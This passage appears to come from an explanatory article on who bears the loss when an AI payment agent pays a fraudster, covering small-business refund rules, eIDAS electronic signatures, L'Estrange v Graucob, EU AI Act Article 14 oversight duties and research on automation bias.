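The rule also protects the smallest businesses. If Reid's firm has fewer than ten employees and a small enough turnover, it could probably recover most of the £4,800, even though her signature was valid. If the agent had paid the thief under a standing mandate, the claim would be less certain, because the regulator wrote the rule for cases where a fraudster deceives a person.

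### What the law infers from a signature

The EU's eIDAS regulation bars courts from rejecting an electronic signature merely because it is electronic. The strongest kind, a qualified electronic signature, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. It requires a certified signing device and a certificate from an approved provider. A signature from Reid's phone would not automatically meet that standard, though a court could still accept it as evidence. Only a natural person can be a signatory under eIDAS, so an agent that signs a payment order with its own key is not a signatory.

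Neither the cryptography nor legal recognition of a signature establishes that the signer understood the text. Contract law often treats understanding as irrelevant. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), an English court held a café owner to the small print of a contract for a cigarette machine, whether or not she had read it, because she had signed it and nobody had misled her. That rule lets the other side rely on a deal, but it is a poor guide to whether an employee deserves blame for approving a payment when she had a few seconds to decide.

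The EU AI Act focuses more on the conditions under which people supervise machines. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that only pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

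In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. Faas and colleagues found in a drone experiment that overseers may not feel responsible when they have only one action to choose, though a signature would still record the decision as theirs.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise Article 14 for requiring providers to make overseers aware of automation bias instead of regulating the bias directly. Awareness is hard to enforce, and a provider can't control the workload or time pressure at the organisation that uses its system. They propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI. Otherwise a company could warn its overseers about automation bias, leave their screens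 and workloads unchanged, and later use the warning to blame them.
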